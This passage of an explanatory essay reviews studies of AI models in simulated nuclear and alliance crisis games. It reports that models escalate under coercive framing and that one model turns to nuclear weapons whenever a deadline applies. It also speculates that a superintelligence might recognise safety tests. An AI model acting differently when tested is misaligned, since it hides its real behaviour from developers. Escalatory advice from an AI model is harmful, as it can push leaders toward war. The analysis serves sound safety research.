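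*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the instructions emphasised coercion, and their behaviour also changed with the language of the prompt. Models were therefore still sensitive to framing in the spring of 2026. None of these experiments includes the most capable models released in the second half of the year.

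### From language models to superintelligence

These experiments cannot show how perfectly rational rivals would behave. Current models change their recommendations when someone repeats a question or asks them to reason in another language, which a perfect reasoner with fixed goals would not do. Their training data also includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, so a model that cites escalation dominance, the ability to win at each higher level of violence, may be imitating strategists instead of working out its own interests.

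The rivals in these games also could not inspect each other's code, make binding promises, or build a new system together, all of which might help superintelligent systems avoid war. Chupilkin's players could send messages, but the messages were not binding. The 42.5% rate of war is therefore weak evidence of what would happen between agents that could prove their intentions.

The results apply more directly to AI that advises governments than to AI that controls weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already help shape discussion among human strategists. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that games like Payne's are hypothetical because governments are unlikely ever to let machines decide on a launch. It still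 predicts that AI will make humans more likely to start a war, through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

None of these studies measured whether a leader would follow a model's advice. A president might ignore a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or might come to see such threats as normal after reading many such recommendations. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

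Payne's experiments provide some evidence about machines' goals. The models could predict opponents, manage their reputations and analyse their own weaknesses, but they differed greatly in how much violence they would accept. Greater intelligence would not necessarily remove those differences.

Developers might also misjudge the goals they have trained into a system. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 accepted losing and rarely turned to nuclear weapons, but it turned to them in every game with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline could reasonably have called it safe. A superintelligence might behave more consistently, but its developers would still have to think of the right situations to test, and it might recognise the tests.
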